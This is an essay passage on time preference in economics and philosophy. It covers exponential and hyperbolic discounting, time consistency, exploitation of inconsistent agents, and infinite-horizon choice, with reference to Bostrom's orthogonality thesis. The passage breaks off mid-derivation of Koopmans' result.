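# Can a rational agent care about any time it likes? Time preference and the limits of the orthogonality thesis

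## The question and the terms it needs

Time preference is the tendency to care more or less about an event because of when it happens. A person who would rather have a small treat today than a larger one next month may have such a preference, and so may a person who saves the best dish for last. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) dates the economic study of the subject to 1834, when John Rae tried to explain why some nations are richer than others. Philosophers discussed it much earlier. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) traces criticism of favouring near pleasures back to Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates compares it to the way near objects look larger than far ones. Most of this work concerns people who favour the near future. A wider question is whether rationality limits how an agent may weigh different times. The answer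 bears on the orthogonality thesis, a claim from the philosophy of artificial intelligence that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

Suppose an agent cares more about the world in a thousand years than about the world tomorrow. Given the choice between benefiting a million people tomorrow and giving a somewhat smaller benefit to a million people a thousand years from now, it chooses the later one. It has its facts right, estimates the odds correctly, and is good at getting what it wants. Is anything wrong with it? Contributors to the web forum LessWrong disagreed about such an agent in 2011. Part of the difficulty is that the question has several meanings, and separating them requires a few definitions.

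### Goals, histories and time weights

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Most people want money as a means to other things, but a miser may want it as a final goal. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means that serve one's goals, whatever they are. The thousand-year agent has plenty of this skill, so if it builds a sea wall for the people of the distant future, it builds one that will last.

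A history is a complete course of events, from the first moment under consideration to the last. A utility function puts a number on every history, and the agent prefers the history with the higher number. Time weights enter only when that number is a sum over moments:

U = w(1)·u(1) + w(2)·u(2) + w(3)·u(3) + …

Here u(t) measures how good the events at time t are, and the time weight w(t) is the number the agent multiplies that value by. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling all of them leaves every ranking unchanged. If the thousand-year agent gives tomorrow a weight of 1 and a day a thousand years away a weight of 2, it will give up 10 units of good tomorrow for anything more than 5 units on the later day.

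Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, uses a sum of this form for society as a whole and points out that the form doesn't fix the weights, which could equal 1 at every time. Her version also separates the weight on each time from the number of people alive then. An agent that favours the distant future only because it expects far more people to live then may still weight all times equally and have no unusual attitude to time.

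Economists most often represent time preference with the discounted-utility model, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937. It gives an event k years away the weight (1/(1+ρ))^k, where ρ is the rate of pure time preference. At 3 per cent a year, an event ten years away has a weight of about 0.74. The formula also works with a negative rate. At minus 0.1 per cent a year, the weight rises to about 2.7 after a thousand years, which roughly matches the preferences of the agent described above. Frederick and colleagues stress that Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of utilities weighted this way, and that he disavowed any connection between the model and welfare.

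Some preferences over histories don't fit the form. A weighted sum can't represent a preference between a steady life and one with large ups and downs when both have the same total, or a wish for life to get better as it goes on, whatever its total. Podgorski treats that wish as a preference for a certain kind of story, which happens to require its episodes to come in a certain order, and distinguishes it from caring about times as such.

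### Dates and delays

"In a thousand years" is ambiguous. An agent that uses the words in 2026 may mean the year 3026. Its weights are then date-based, meaning that they attach to calendar dates and are the same whenever the agent chooses. In 2500 it will still be working for 3026, and in 3026 the year it cares about most will be the present one. Or the agent may mean a thousand years after whenever it is choosing. Its weights are then delay-based, and the date it cares about most moves forward as time passes. In 2500 it will work for 3500, and in 3026 for 4026.

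Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, calls delay-based preferences "time invariant". The agent judges a payment by its distance from the moment of evaluation, which Halevy describes as "stopwatch time", and the calendar date makes no difference. Date-based weights can arise outside philosophical examples. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, show that a group whose members discount at different rates may choose as if it measured time from a fixed date, even though each member alone considers only the delay.

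Philosophers make nearly the same distinction with the words "centred" and "uncentred". Podgorski illustrates an uncentred bias with Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. Garfield would choose an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday over the same operation with anaesthetic on a Monday, and he is relieved to learn that a childhood accident happened on a Tuesday. Near bias, a pure time preference for having good things soon and bad things late, is centred because what counts as soon depends on when the agent chooses.

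### Other reasons to discount

People care less about later benefits for many reasons other than time itself. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for caring less about a future consequence for any reason, and "time preference" only for preferring immediate utility over delayed utility. A pure time preference is the preference that remains after setting aside risk, growth and the other effects of delay.

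Growth matters because an extra 100 dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Someone who earns 30,000 dollars now and expects to earn 60,000 in ten years has reason to want the 100 dollars now. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to income, the later 100 dollars counts for half as much, even though she cares equally about both years. Irving Fisher's 1930 work suggests removing this effect by considering a person who consumes the same amount in both periods and checking whether she still prefers the earlier gain.

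Waiting also has an opportunity cost. Money in hand can earn interest, so someone who weights all times equally will still prefer 100 dollars today to 100 dollars next year. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* gives the example of a blackbird that stays by a raspberry bush until the fruit ripens, burning energy and missing food elsewhere.

The blackbird runs a risk as well, since a flock of crows may arrive first and eat everything. Risk of this kind can look exactly like impatience. Let h be the chance of losing a benefit in any one year, given that it has survived until then. The benefit lasts one year with probability 1−h, two years with probability (1−h)·(1−h), and t years with probability (1−h)^t. If it is worth V when it comes and nothing if the crows get it, its average value today is

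(1−h)^t · V.

This is the discounted-utility formula again, with 1−h in place of 1/(1+ρ). A person who weighs all times equally but faces a 1 per cent chance of loss each year will therefore make the same choices as a person in a risk-free world whose rate of pure time preference is about 1.01 per cent. For both, the weight falls to 0.90 after ten years, to 0.37 after a hundred and to about 0.00004 after a thousand. Dasgupta and Maskin state the result in continuous time, where a constant hazard rate r (the chance of loss per unit of time) gives a payoff at time T the weight e^(−rT). When weights shrink by a constant proportion per unit of time, economists call the discounting exponential.

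According to *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998), the equivalence holds only if the agent knows the hazard rate, the rate is constant, and the agent is risk-neutral, which means that it values a gamble at its average payoff. If the agent does not know the rate, its weights follow a different curve. For example, if the yearly chance of loss is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent, the weight drops by 5.5 per cent over the first year but by only about 1.1 per cent between year 50 and year 51, because a benefit that has lasted fifty years very probably has the 1 per cent rate.

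So choices alone do not reveal a pure time preference. To test for one, we have to change the circumstances by guaranteeing the later benefit. Impatience that came from risk should then disappear, while a pure preference should remain. Risk also affects how strong the thousand-year agent's preference must be. If the chance of losing the benefit is 1 per cent a year, the agent will choose the distant benefit over an equal one tomorrow only if it gives the distant day more than about 23,000 times the weight it gives tomorrow.

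Choices that favour the later date are no easier to interpret. Halevy had economics students choose between a payment and another a week later, which ranged from slightly less than the first to about a tenth more. Three of the 130 students who completed both parts of his main experiment took the later payment every time, even when it was 9.90 dollars instead of 10. He took this to imply negative time preference, which in its pure form gives later events more weight than earlier ones. But the students may equally have wanted to keep themselves from spending the money too soon.

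### Reason and final goals

Suppose the thousand-year agent's preference is pure, and that it makes no mistake about risk or growth. David Hume's argument in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), implies that nobody can call the preference unreasonable. Reason, on his account, discovers how ideas relate to one another and which causes have which effects, and neither discovery moves a person who does not already care about the effects. He also held that passions, his word for desires and emotions, do not represent anything. His anger, he wrote, no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does. Because passions represent nothing, they cannot be false, and so they cannot contradict reason. He concluded that a man does not go against reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his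 finger scratched. He added, in a less famous line that is closer to the question of time preference, that it is as little contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater".

Hume did allow that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. The thousand-year agent would make the first mistake if it worked for the people of 3026 when no one would be alive then, and the second if it stored their food in boxes that rot within a century. Even in these cases, Hume held that the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion.

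Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a related claim about artificial agents and named it the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". For example, an extremely intelligent machine could have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom adds that giving a machine a particular goal might still be hard in practice.

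Bostrom takes no stand on whether a final goal can be irrational, so the orthogonality thesis differs from Hume's claim, though the two are easy to confuse. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be intelligent, since he could plan superbly and yet lack some further sensitivity to reasons. The thesis also doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation, because even if some beliefs could motivate an agent by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might override them.

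The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Critics have proposed other exceptions.

### Four meanings of the question

The claim that an agent can have any time preference it likes may mean, first, that any such preference is consistent. Preferences are time-consistent if the agent still prefers the plan it made earlier, provided it has learned nothing new. An agent's ranking of all histories can be consistent today but different next year, and the agent may then spend resources undoing its own work. The delay-based version of the thousand-year agent may have this problem, because the year it cares about most changes as time passes.

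An agent can rank its options without contradiction and still have no best plan. Suppose time has no end, the agent can use some resource only once, and each year of delay makes using it more valuable to the agent. Whatever year it picks, the next would have been better.

The claim may also be that such a preference is beyond rational criticism, and showing that the preference is consistent does not settle this. Podgorski separates structural requirements of rationality, which concern whether an agent's attitudes fit together, from substantive ones, which concern whether the agent has good reason for them. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples violates a structural requirement. Garfield violates no structural requirement, so if he is making a mistake, it is a substantive one, because the day of the week gives him no reason to mind a pain more. A follower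 of Hume would answer that he doesn't need a reason for this preference.

Finally, "can have" may mean "can keep". An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so Bostrom infers that it has an instrumental reason to protect them from change. He also describes cases in which it would change them on purpose, for instance to make others trust its promises. An agent that can rewrite itself might therefore start with a time preference and soon remove it.

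These four claims serve as tests below, and a time preference may pass some and fail others. Bostrom's thesis could still hold if some time preferences are open to criticism, since he allowed for that. His caveat about self-modifying minds covers preferences that no such agent would keep. He made no such allowance for preferences that lead an agent to undo its own plans or leave it without a best plan. Whether those count against the thesis depends on how much consistency his notion of intelligence already includes.

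## Test whether plans stay the same as time passes

Samuelson introduced the discounted-utility model in a 1937 paper on how to measure the satisfaction a person gets from different amounts of income. Fievet (2021) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that his treatment of time was only a step towards that goal. He imagined giving someone a sum of money and watching how fast she spent it. If she discounts later satisfaction at a constant rate and her unspent money earns interest, the pattern of her spending shows how quickly the value of extra income falls as her income rises. If she spends at a steady pace, her discount rate must equal the interest rate.

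Samuelson made the discount rate constant "for simplicity". He warned that the model was arbitrary, both in this and in its assumption that satisfaction at each moment depends only on consumption at that moment. He also noticed that with a constant rate, the spender will make the same decisions whether she measures every delay from the start of the period or from the moment she chooses.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who plans his consumption over some period and is free to revise the plan later. Strotz found that if the weight this person gives to a date depends on how far away it is, he will usually abandon the plan, even when his desires and means turn out just as he expected. Giving weight to a date for its own sake does not cause this problem. If Strotz wants champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, he has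 no reason to change his mind as the day approaches.

### Why delay-based weights must be exponential

Write d(n) for the weight that an agent gives to events n days away. On day 0 the agent compares day t with day t+1 by the ratio d(t+1)/d(t). By day s both delays have shrunk by s days, so the ratio that matters is now d(t+1−s)/d(t−s). If the two ratios differ, some choice will expose the difference. Offer the agent either x on day t or y on day t+1, with amounts such that x/y lies between the two ratios. The agent will prefer one reward on day 0 and the other on day s, although it has learned nothing in between. To rule this out for every pair of days, the ratio d(n+1)/d(n) must be the same for all n. Call it g, and set d(0) = 1. Then d(1) = g, d(2) = g·g, and in general

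d(n) = g^n.

An agent with these weights never reverses its ranking of plans. On day s it gives a reward on day t the weight g^(t−s), which is the original weight g^t divided by g^s. Every remaining reward's weight is divided by the same number, so the ranking of the remaining plans doesn't change. In Strotz's example, a person with such weights gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative weight in 1956 as he does in 1957.

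The proof doesn't require g to be below 1. If g is 1, the agent weights all times equally. If g is 1.001 a year, the agent has a negative time preference and gives the year 3026 about 1.65 times the weight of 2526, whether it chooses in 2026 or in 2500. Strotz stated no upper limit on g. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a recent philosophical manuscript, describes the usual ban on negative discount rates as arbitrary.

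Some delay-based agents that favour the far future fail this test, however. The agent in the first section cares most about whatever year is a thousand years ahead. Its weights rise up to that point and then fall, so the ratio of each year's weight to the previous year's is above 1 at first and below 1 later. An agent with a constant g above 1 has no favourite year, because it always cares more about the next one.

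### Preference reversal

An agent that weights rewards by 1/(1+D), where D is the delay in days, can reverse its preference as time passes, for example when choosing between 10 units on day 10 and 15 units on day 12. The table shows how this agent and one with g = 0.9 value each reward on three different days.

| Day of choice | Weights | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/(1+D) | 0.91 | 1.15 |
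| 7 | 1/(1+D) | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1/(1+D) | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 0.9^D | 3.49 | 4.24 |
| 7 | 0.9^D | 7.29 | 8.86 |
| 10 | 0.9^D | 10.00 | 12.15 |

The first agent plans to wait for the 15, becomes indifferent on day 7, and takes the 10 on day 10. The exponential agent waits because it always values the later reward at 1.215 times the earlier one.

Economists call weights like 1/(1+D) hyperbolic. The discount rate per day falls as the delay grows, so a two-day wait matters a lot when it starts now and very little when it starts in a year. In a common simplification, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the rate is high between now and the next period, and lower but constant between later periods. Economists proposed these models to explain a pattern in people's answers. According to *A General Theory of Time Preferences* (Ok and Masatlioglu, 2003), most people seem to prefer 100 dollars now to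 110 tomorrow, but 110 dollars in a year and a day to 100 in a year.

People give both answers on the same day, so that pattern isn't yet a reversal. An agent with date-based weights that always gives day t the weight 1/(1+t) answers every question on day 0 exactly as the hyperbolic agent does. On day 10 it still values the two rewards at 0.91 and 1.15, so it waits for the 15. To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter has to ask again on day 10. Few experiments have done so. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* reports that in those few, many of the people who changed their minds had given answers on the first day that fitted exponential discounting.

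People with no time weights may also give the same answers. Ok and Masatlioglu discuss a model by Ariel Rubinstein in which a person ignores the dates when they seem similar and compares only the prizes. A delay of a year seems similar to a delay of a year and a day, while today and tomorrow seem different. They also discuss Daniel Read's proposal that people discount more in total over a period when they consider it whole than when they consider it in two parts.

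Either model allows a person to prefer $100 today to $250 in two weeks, $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today. No weights can represent this cycle. The person holds all three preferences at once, so they conflict before any time has passed.

### Postponing for ever

An agent with inconsistent time preferences can put off a job forever and gain nothing from it. Suppose an agent gives today a weight of 1, tomorrow a weight of 2 and the day after a weight of 1, and has a job worth 10 before weighting, whenever it is done. Doing the job today is worth 10, doing it tomorrow 20, and doing it the day after 10, so the agent plans to do it tomorrow. But when tomorrow arrives, it has a weight of 1 and the next day has a weight of 2, so the agent postpones the job again, and it never does it. This agent has a best plan every day, unlike the consistent agent in the first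 section, which has no best date to choose.

Strotz suggested in a footnote that someone whose weights rose just after the present would save for a planned purchase but keep putting it off, and so would look like a miser. Strotz thought real misers were more likely to want money for its own sake.

This can happen even when the weights don't rise. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe an agent that cares equally about the present step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. It can stop once and collect a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At each step it prefers to wait one more step for a slightly larger reward, so it never collects anything. An exponential agent with g = 0.9 and the same offers stops at the third step and collects 3/4.

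### Weights that change with age

Strotz's result covers agents whose weights depend only on delay. People may also become more patient as they grow older, so Lattimore and Hutter let the whole list of weights change at every step. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent gives, at step k, to a reward at step t. They prove that the weights are time-consistent exactly when, for every k, there is a number α_k such that

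d_k(t) = α_k · d_1(t) for every t from k onwards.

The agent's plans stay the same as time passes if and only if, at each step k, its weights on the remaining dates are its step 1 weights multiplied by a single positive number α_k. This condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged. It is also necessary. For any two remaining dates, the rewards can be set so that the agent is indifferent at step 1 between one reward at the earlier date and another at the later date. If its plans stay the same, it must also be indifferent at step k, so the ratio between the two weights must be the same at both steps. Since this holds for every pair of remaining dates, one number α_k works for all of them.

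An agent that becomes more patient can therefore break its plans just as an impatient one can. Suppose that at step 1 an agent gives steps 1, 2 and 3 the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and that it can have either 10 at step 2 or 15 at step 3. These are worth 5 and 3.75 to it, so it plans to take the 10. By step 2 it has become more patient and gives steps 2 and 3 the weights 1 and 0.9. The options are now worth 10 and 13.5, so it waits for the 15. It would have kept to its plan if its new weights had been 1 and 0.5, which are twice the old weights for those steps.

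The theorem also shows how to build a consistent agent. If an agent gives each calendar date any fixed weight and uses the same weights at every step, every α_k is 1 and the condition holds. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, apart from rescaling, every consistent agent has weights of this kind. Consistent agents therefore include one that cares equally about every day until the end of 2030 and not at all about later days, one that cares only about years whose number is prime, Garfield with his hatred of Monday pains, and the date-based agent that cares most about 3026. An agent that always cares only about the next four years is inconsistent, because a project that delivers its benefits in five years is worthless to it today but will be worth funding a year from now.

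Lattimore and Hutter restrict weights to numbers between 0 and 1, so their theorem as stated doesn't cover weights that grow without limit. But the step about ratios doesn't depend on that restriction.

The blackbird at the raspberry bush also passes this test, even if it doesn't know how often crows come. Its chance of getting the fruit on a given day may fall along a curve that looks hyperbolic. But if the fruit is still there on day s, the bird divides its original chance for each later day by its original chance for day s, which is the rescaling the theorem requires.

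So consistency leaves an agent free to care about times in any pattern today. It limits only what the agent may care about later, given that pattern.

Real agents may satisfy the condition only roughly, and Lattimore and Hutter also set a limit on how much this can cost. They measure the loss by the agent's first set of weights, as the value of its best original plan minus the value of what it actually does. With rewards between 0 and 1,

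loss ≤ ε + D(1,t) + D(1,2) + D(2,3) + … + D(t−1,t).

Here D(j,k) is the sum of the differences between the weights at steps j and k over the dates still ahead, and t is the step by which the original plan has at most ε of value left to deliver. If any two sets of weights differ by 0.001 in total and the plan has no value left after 100 steps, the loss is at most about 0.1. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, and so is ignoring everything beyond a sufficiently distant step. But small differences can accumulate, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the loss comes close to this bound.

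### The exploitation argument

The usual argument against inconsistent agents is that others can take advantage of them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls an agent exploitable if someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss of something it values. The agent with weights 1/(1+D) seems to fit this description. Suppose it starts with a claim to 10 units on day 10. On day 0, a trader offers to exchange this for a claim to 15 units on day 12, for a fee of 0.1. The agent values the new claim at 1.15 and the old one at 0.91, so it pays. On day 10, the trader offers the old claim back for a fee of 1. The agent now values the 10 immediate units at 10 and the 15 units due in two days at 5, so it pays again. It ends with its original 10 units, minus 1.1 in fees.

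The agent would have done better to refuse both trades, under both its day 0 weights and its day 10 weights. The trader has taken no risk and can begin again with another pair of dates. An exponential agent with g = 0.9 would accept the first trade and refuse the second.

The agent loses money only if it fails to look ahead. If it knows on day 0 that it will sell the new claim back on day 10, it can see that paying the first fee would gain it nothing, so it doesn't pay. Strotz called this strategy consistent planning, in which the agent looks for the best plan among those it will actually carry out. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's successive selves as players in a game who choose one action each, and work backwards from the last player.

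In one of their examples, the agent can take 4 units at step 1 and nothing afterwards, or take 1 unit and continue. If it continues, it can either take 3 units at step 2, or take 1 unit at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1 it gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so the three plans are worth 8, 5 and 9 respectively. It would prefer to continue and wait for the 3 units at step 3. But at step 2 its weights for steps 2 and 3 will be 3 and 1, so it will take the 3 units at once. Continuing is therefore worth 5, less than the 8 it gets from stopping, so the agent takes the 4 units at step 1.

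Foresight protects this agent from the worst result, but it still gets 8, while a consistent agent with the same first weights would get 9. Foresight can also leave the right choice unclear. In the game with rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, an agent that cares about only two steps has two stable ways of behaving. Either its selves at odd steps are ready to stop, or its selves at even steps are. In both cases it no longer postpones for ever. The first self does better if the even selves stop, because it then gets 2/3 a step later instead of 1/2 at once. Lattimore and Hutter regard the existence of more than one stable way of behaving as another reason to give an agent consistent weights.

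An agent may instead bind itself. On day 0 it could buy the claim to 15 on terms that forbid a resale, so the trader could not offer a second trade. Strotz took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were sure what they would want later and what opportunities they would have. An agent that can rewrite its own weights could prevent the conflict more directly by doing so. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person at odds with his later self, as long as he takes the conflict into account.

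Others question whether there is one agent to exploit. If the agent on day 0 and the agent on day 10 are two parties with different goals, each bought something it wanted at a price it accepted. A dealer who buys a painting from one person and sells it to another at a profit doesn't show that either is irrational. Different goals don't have to produce a fight either, since neighbours with different goals often make agreements. Strotz himself wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and compared them to brothers who control a family estate one after another.

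Agreements between an agent's successive selves are harder to enforce than agreements between neighbours. The earlier self acts first, and the later self can reciprocate only by doing what the earlier self wanted, after the earlier self is gone. Either someone else must hold the later self to the agreement, or the agent must be disposed to keep it.

Treating the selves as separate agents also weakens other arguments about rationality. Exploiting someone with cyclic preferences also usually takes several trades, so a defender of separate selves can't use those losses to show that cycles are irrational. He can still object that the preferences in a cycle conflict at one moment. Deciding and acting take time too, and an agent on day 0 relies on its later selves to carry out its decisions. The hyperbolic agent can predict its reversal from its current weights, so it can't treat the change as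 a surprise.

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* raises a further objection, using the example of someone who discounts at 5 per cent in every period except one, when she discounts at 4.99 per cent. A trader could in principle exploit her, but only if he knew about the deviation and was waiting for it. If she has good reason to think that no such trader exists, it is hard to see why the deviation makes her irrational. Lattimore and Hutter's limit also supports this objection, because it makes the harm from an inconsistency depend on how large the inconsistency is. The objection is weaker in the case of the agent that never does its job, because that agent loses everything even without a trader.

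### Is exponential discounting required?

Even if inconsistency is always a fault, a date-based agent can avoid it without discounting exponentially. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* shows the difference between consistency and exponential discounting with three conditions adapted from Halevy. Preferences satisfy Stationarity if, on a single day, moving two rewards by the same number of days never changes which one the agent prefers. They satisfy Invariance if they are delay-based, and Consistency if they are time-consistent. Any two of these conditions imply the third.

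Each condition can hold without the other two, as agents described above show. The hyperbolic agent satisfies only Invariance, and the agent that always gives day t the weight 1/(1+t) satisfies only Consistency. An agent that discounts exponentially on any given day, but at a rate that falls as the agent ages, satisfies only Stationarity.

Exponential discounting follows from Stationarity together with standard assumptions about preference, but Stationarity is not obviously a requirement of reason. Someone may prefer fish, vegetables, fish to vegetables, fish, vegetables over the next three days. If a day of fish is added to the start of both plans, she may change her mind because she dislikes having fish twice in a row. The manuscript therefore derives Stationarity from two other conditions. Preferences should satisfy Consistency if it should not matter where the present moment falls, and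 Invariance if the calendar date should not matter in itself.

Birthdays, appointments and limited lifespans seem to be counterexamples to the second claim. The philosopher Katie Steele, whose reply the manuscript endorses, follows Strotz in counting champagne on a birthday as a different good from champagne on another day. The date then changes the value of the outcome, and the time weights can remain exponential. But the agent that cares most about 3026 can do the same. Any date-based weight w(t) equals the exponential weight g^t multiplied by w(t)/g^t, and the agent can include the second factor in the value of the outcome. A critic who wants to forbid this has to explain why a birthday may change the value of champagne but the year 3026 may not change the value of a meal. The agent's plans are stable either way, so the critic can't appeal to their stability to justify the distinction.

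The claim about the present moment faces a different difficulty, since people's tastes change and nobody thinks every such change is irrational. Someone who once preferred chocolate ice cream and now prefers coffee need not act on the earlier preference. If rational preferences can change, so can rational plans. Brian Hedden has discussed requiring only a person's ultimate preferences to stay the same, and Richard Pettigrew proposes that she combine the preferences of her selves at different times. The manuscript concludes that exponential discounting may be a standard only for people whose preferences are stable.

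Even for them, the argument doesn't determine the discount rate, because steep discounting, equal weights and a negative rate all satisfy the three conditions. The author considers a stricter condition that would force the rate to zero. Under it, someone who prefers a red car to a blue one must still prefer the red car if it comes in a hundred years and the blue one comes today. The author suspects that arguments for a rate of zero must give up Hume's view that no preference is open to criticism on its own.

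## Test whether a best plan exists when the future has no end

Time-consistent preferences don't guarantee a best plan. Suppose an agent owns a bottle of wine that it can open in any year, or never. Opening it in year t is worth 1.01^t, which is 1 now, 2.70 in a hundred years and about 21,000 in a thousand. Never opening it is worth nothing, so that is the worst option. The agent can compare any two of these options, its ranking contains no cycles, and the ranking stays the same from year to year. But whichever year it picks, the next is 1 per cent better, so no plan is best.

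An agent that weights all years equally has this problem if the wine improves by 1 per cent a year. An agent with a negative time preference has the same problem if its weights grow by 1 per cent a year, even if the wine always tastes the same.

The problem is milder when the value has a ceiling. If opening the bottle in year t is worth 1 − 0.5^t, later is still always better, but an agent that waits ten years gets more than 99.9 per cent of the ceiling. If it is worth 1.01^t instead, no year is close to good enough, because waiting another 70 years always doubles the value.

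### A last year or a risk of loss

Suppose the agent knows that year 100 is the last. In year 100 it opens the bottle, because nothing comes later. In year 99 opening is worth 2.68 and waiting is worth 2.70, so it waits, and it waits in every earlier year for the same reason. With a last year, a best plan always exists here, because the agent has only finitely many years to choose from. But that plan depends entirely on the end date. If the last year is 1000, the agent waits 900 years longer.

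A risk of losing the bottle can also settle the matter. If the agent loses an unopened bottle with probability h each year, a plan to open it in year t is worth on average

((1−h) · 1.01)^t.

The average value falls with t when (1−h) · 1.01 is below 1, that is, when h is above about 0.99 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, waiting a year lowers the average value from 1 to 0.9999, so the agent opens the bottle at once. At a risk of 0.5 per cent, it keeps waiting. The bottle then has only a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, but it would be worth so much by then that planning to open it at that point has an average value of about 139. Each further delay raises the average value, but an agent that always waits will lose the bottle with probability 1.

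This fix can fail if the agent is unsure how large the risk is. Suppose the agent gives a 99 per cent probability to a yearly risk of 5 per cent and a 1 per cent probability to no risk. The chance of no risk alone adds 0.01 · 1.01^t to the expected value of opening the bottle in year t. That amount passes 1 in year 463 and keeps growing without limit, so again there is no best year.

Negative time preference causes less trouble when the agent can use a resource little by little. Suppose the agent gives each year 1 per cent more weight than the year before, has a fortune that earns 3 per cent a year, and values consuming c in a year at −1/c. An extra dollar then counts for a quarter as much when consumption doubles. If consumption stays the same, saving a dollar for a year multiplies its weighted value by 1.01 · 1.03, or about 1.04. Consumption growth of about 2 per cent a year cancels this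 gain. The best plan is therefore to spend just under 1 per cent of the fortune every year, so the agent saves most of its income but doesn't postpone spending for ever.

### Adding up an endless stream

With the bottle, the agent has only a single event to value. Most plans affect every year, and adding up their value over an endless future may not give a usable total. A stream worth 1 every year and a stream worth 2 every year both have infinite totals, so comparing totals does not show that the second is better. A stream that alternates between 1 and −1 has running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which never settle. Discounting solves both problems. With a weight of 0.99^t, starting from year 0, the steady streams have totals of 100 and 200.

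The overtaking criterion, which economists credit to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, avoids infinite totals by comparing running totals. Stream a is better than stream b if there is some year N such that

(a(1) − b(1)) + … + (a(T) − b(T)) > 0 for every T from N onwards.

Without discounting, this criterion ranks 2 every year above 1 every year. An agent with growing weights can use it too, if it first multiplies each year's value by that year's weight. But *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky 1996) points out that the criterion can't rank two streams whose running totals keep crossing. For example, it can't rank stream A, worth 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, against stream B, worth 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on.

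| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Running total of B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A leads after every odd year and B after every even year, so neither overtakes the other for good.

In the bottle example, the overtaking criterion ranks every option. Opening the bottle in year 50 beats opening it in year 49, because the running total is higher from year 50 onwards. The agent still has no best year, so being able to compare all the options doesn't guarantee that one of them is best.

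If we compare long-run averages, A and B tie, because each running total divided by the number of years approaches 1. But this method disregards any finite number of generations, however large. A million years of misery followed by a steady 1 has the same long-run average as a steady 1 from the start. Every option for the bottle, including never opening it, has an average of 0. Some streams have no long-run average. For example, if a stream is worth 1 for one year, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, its average keeps swinging between about a third and two thirds.

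Chichilnisky finds a similar gap in Frank Ramsey's criterion, which adds up how far each year falls short of a "bliss" level. The criterion works for paths that reach bliss after ten years. It can't compare a path that stays one unit short for ever with one that stays two units short, because both total shortfalls are infinite.

### How Koopmans derived impatience

Tjalling Koopmans approached the problem from the other direction. He asked which preferences over endless streams satisfy a few simple conditions, and showed in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) that such conditions imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gives a cleaner version of the result. Here αx is the stream that begins with consumption α and continues with the stream x, delayed by one period,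 while ≽ means "at least as good as" and ≻ means "better than". Apart from a complete and transitive ranking and some technical continuity, the conditions are as follows.

- Sensitivity: αx ≻ βx for some α, β and x. What happens in the first period sometimes matters.
- Independence: αβx ≽ γδx if and only if αβy ≽ γδy. Trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what comes later.
- Stationarity, now applied to whole streams: αx ≽ αy if and only if x ≽ y. Removing a shared first period doesn't change which is better.
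- Constant-equivalence: every stream is exactly as good as some stream that stays at one level for ever.
- Tail robustness: if a stream is better than a constant level β, it is still better when β replaces everything after any sufficiently late date. The same holds for "worse".

Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that these preferences rank streams by

u(x(1)) + ρ·u(x(2)) + ρ·ρ·u(x(3)) + …, with ρ between 0 and 1.

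Stationarity makes the ratio between successive weights constant, as in the test of time consistency. Constant-equivalence pushes that ratio below 1. To see why, imagine a stream that is 10 units above normal in the first year and normal afterwards. Some permanent rise e must be exactly as good. If each year has g times the weight of the year before, then

e · (1 + g + g·g + …) = 10.

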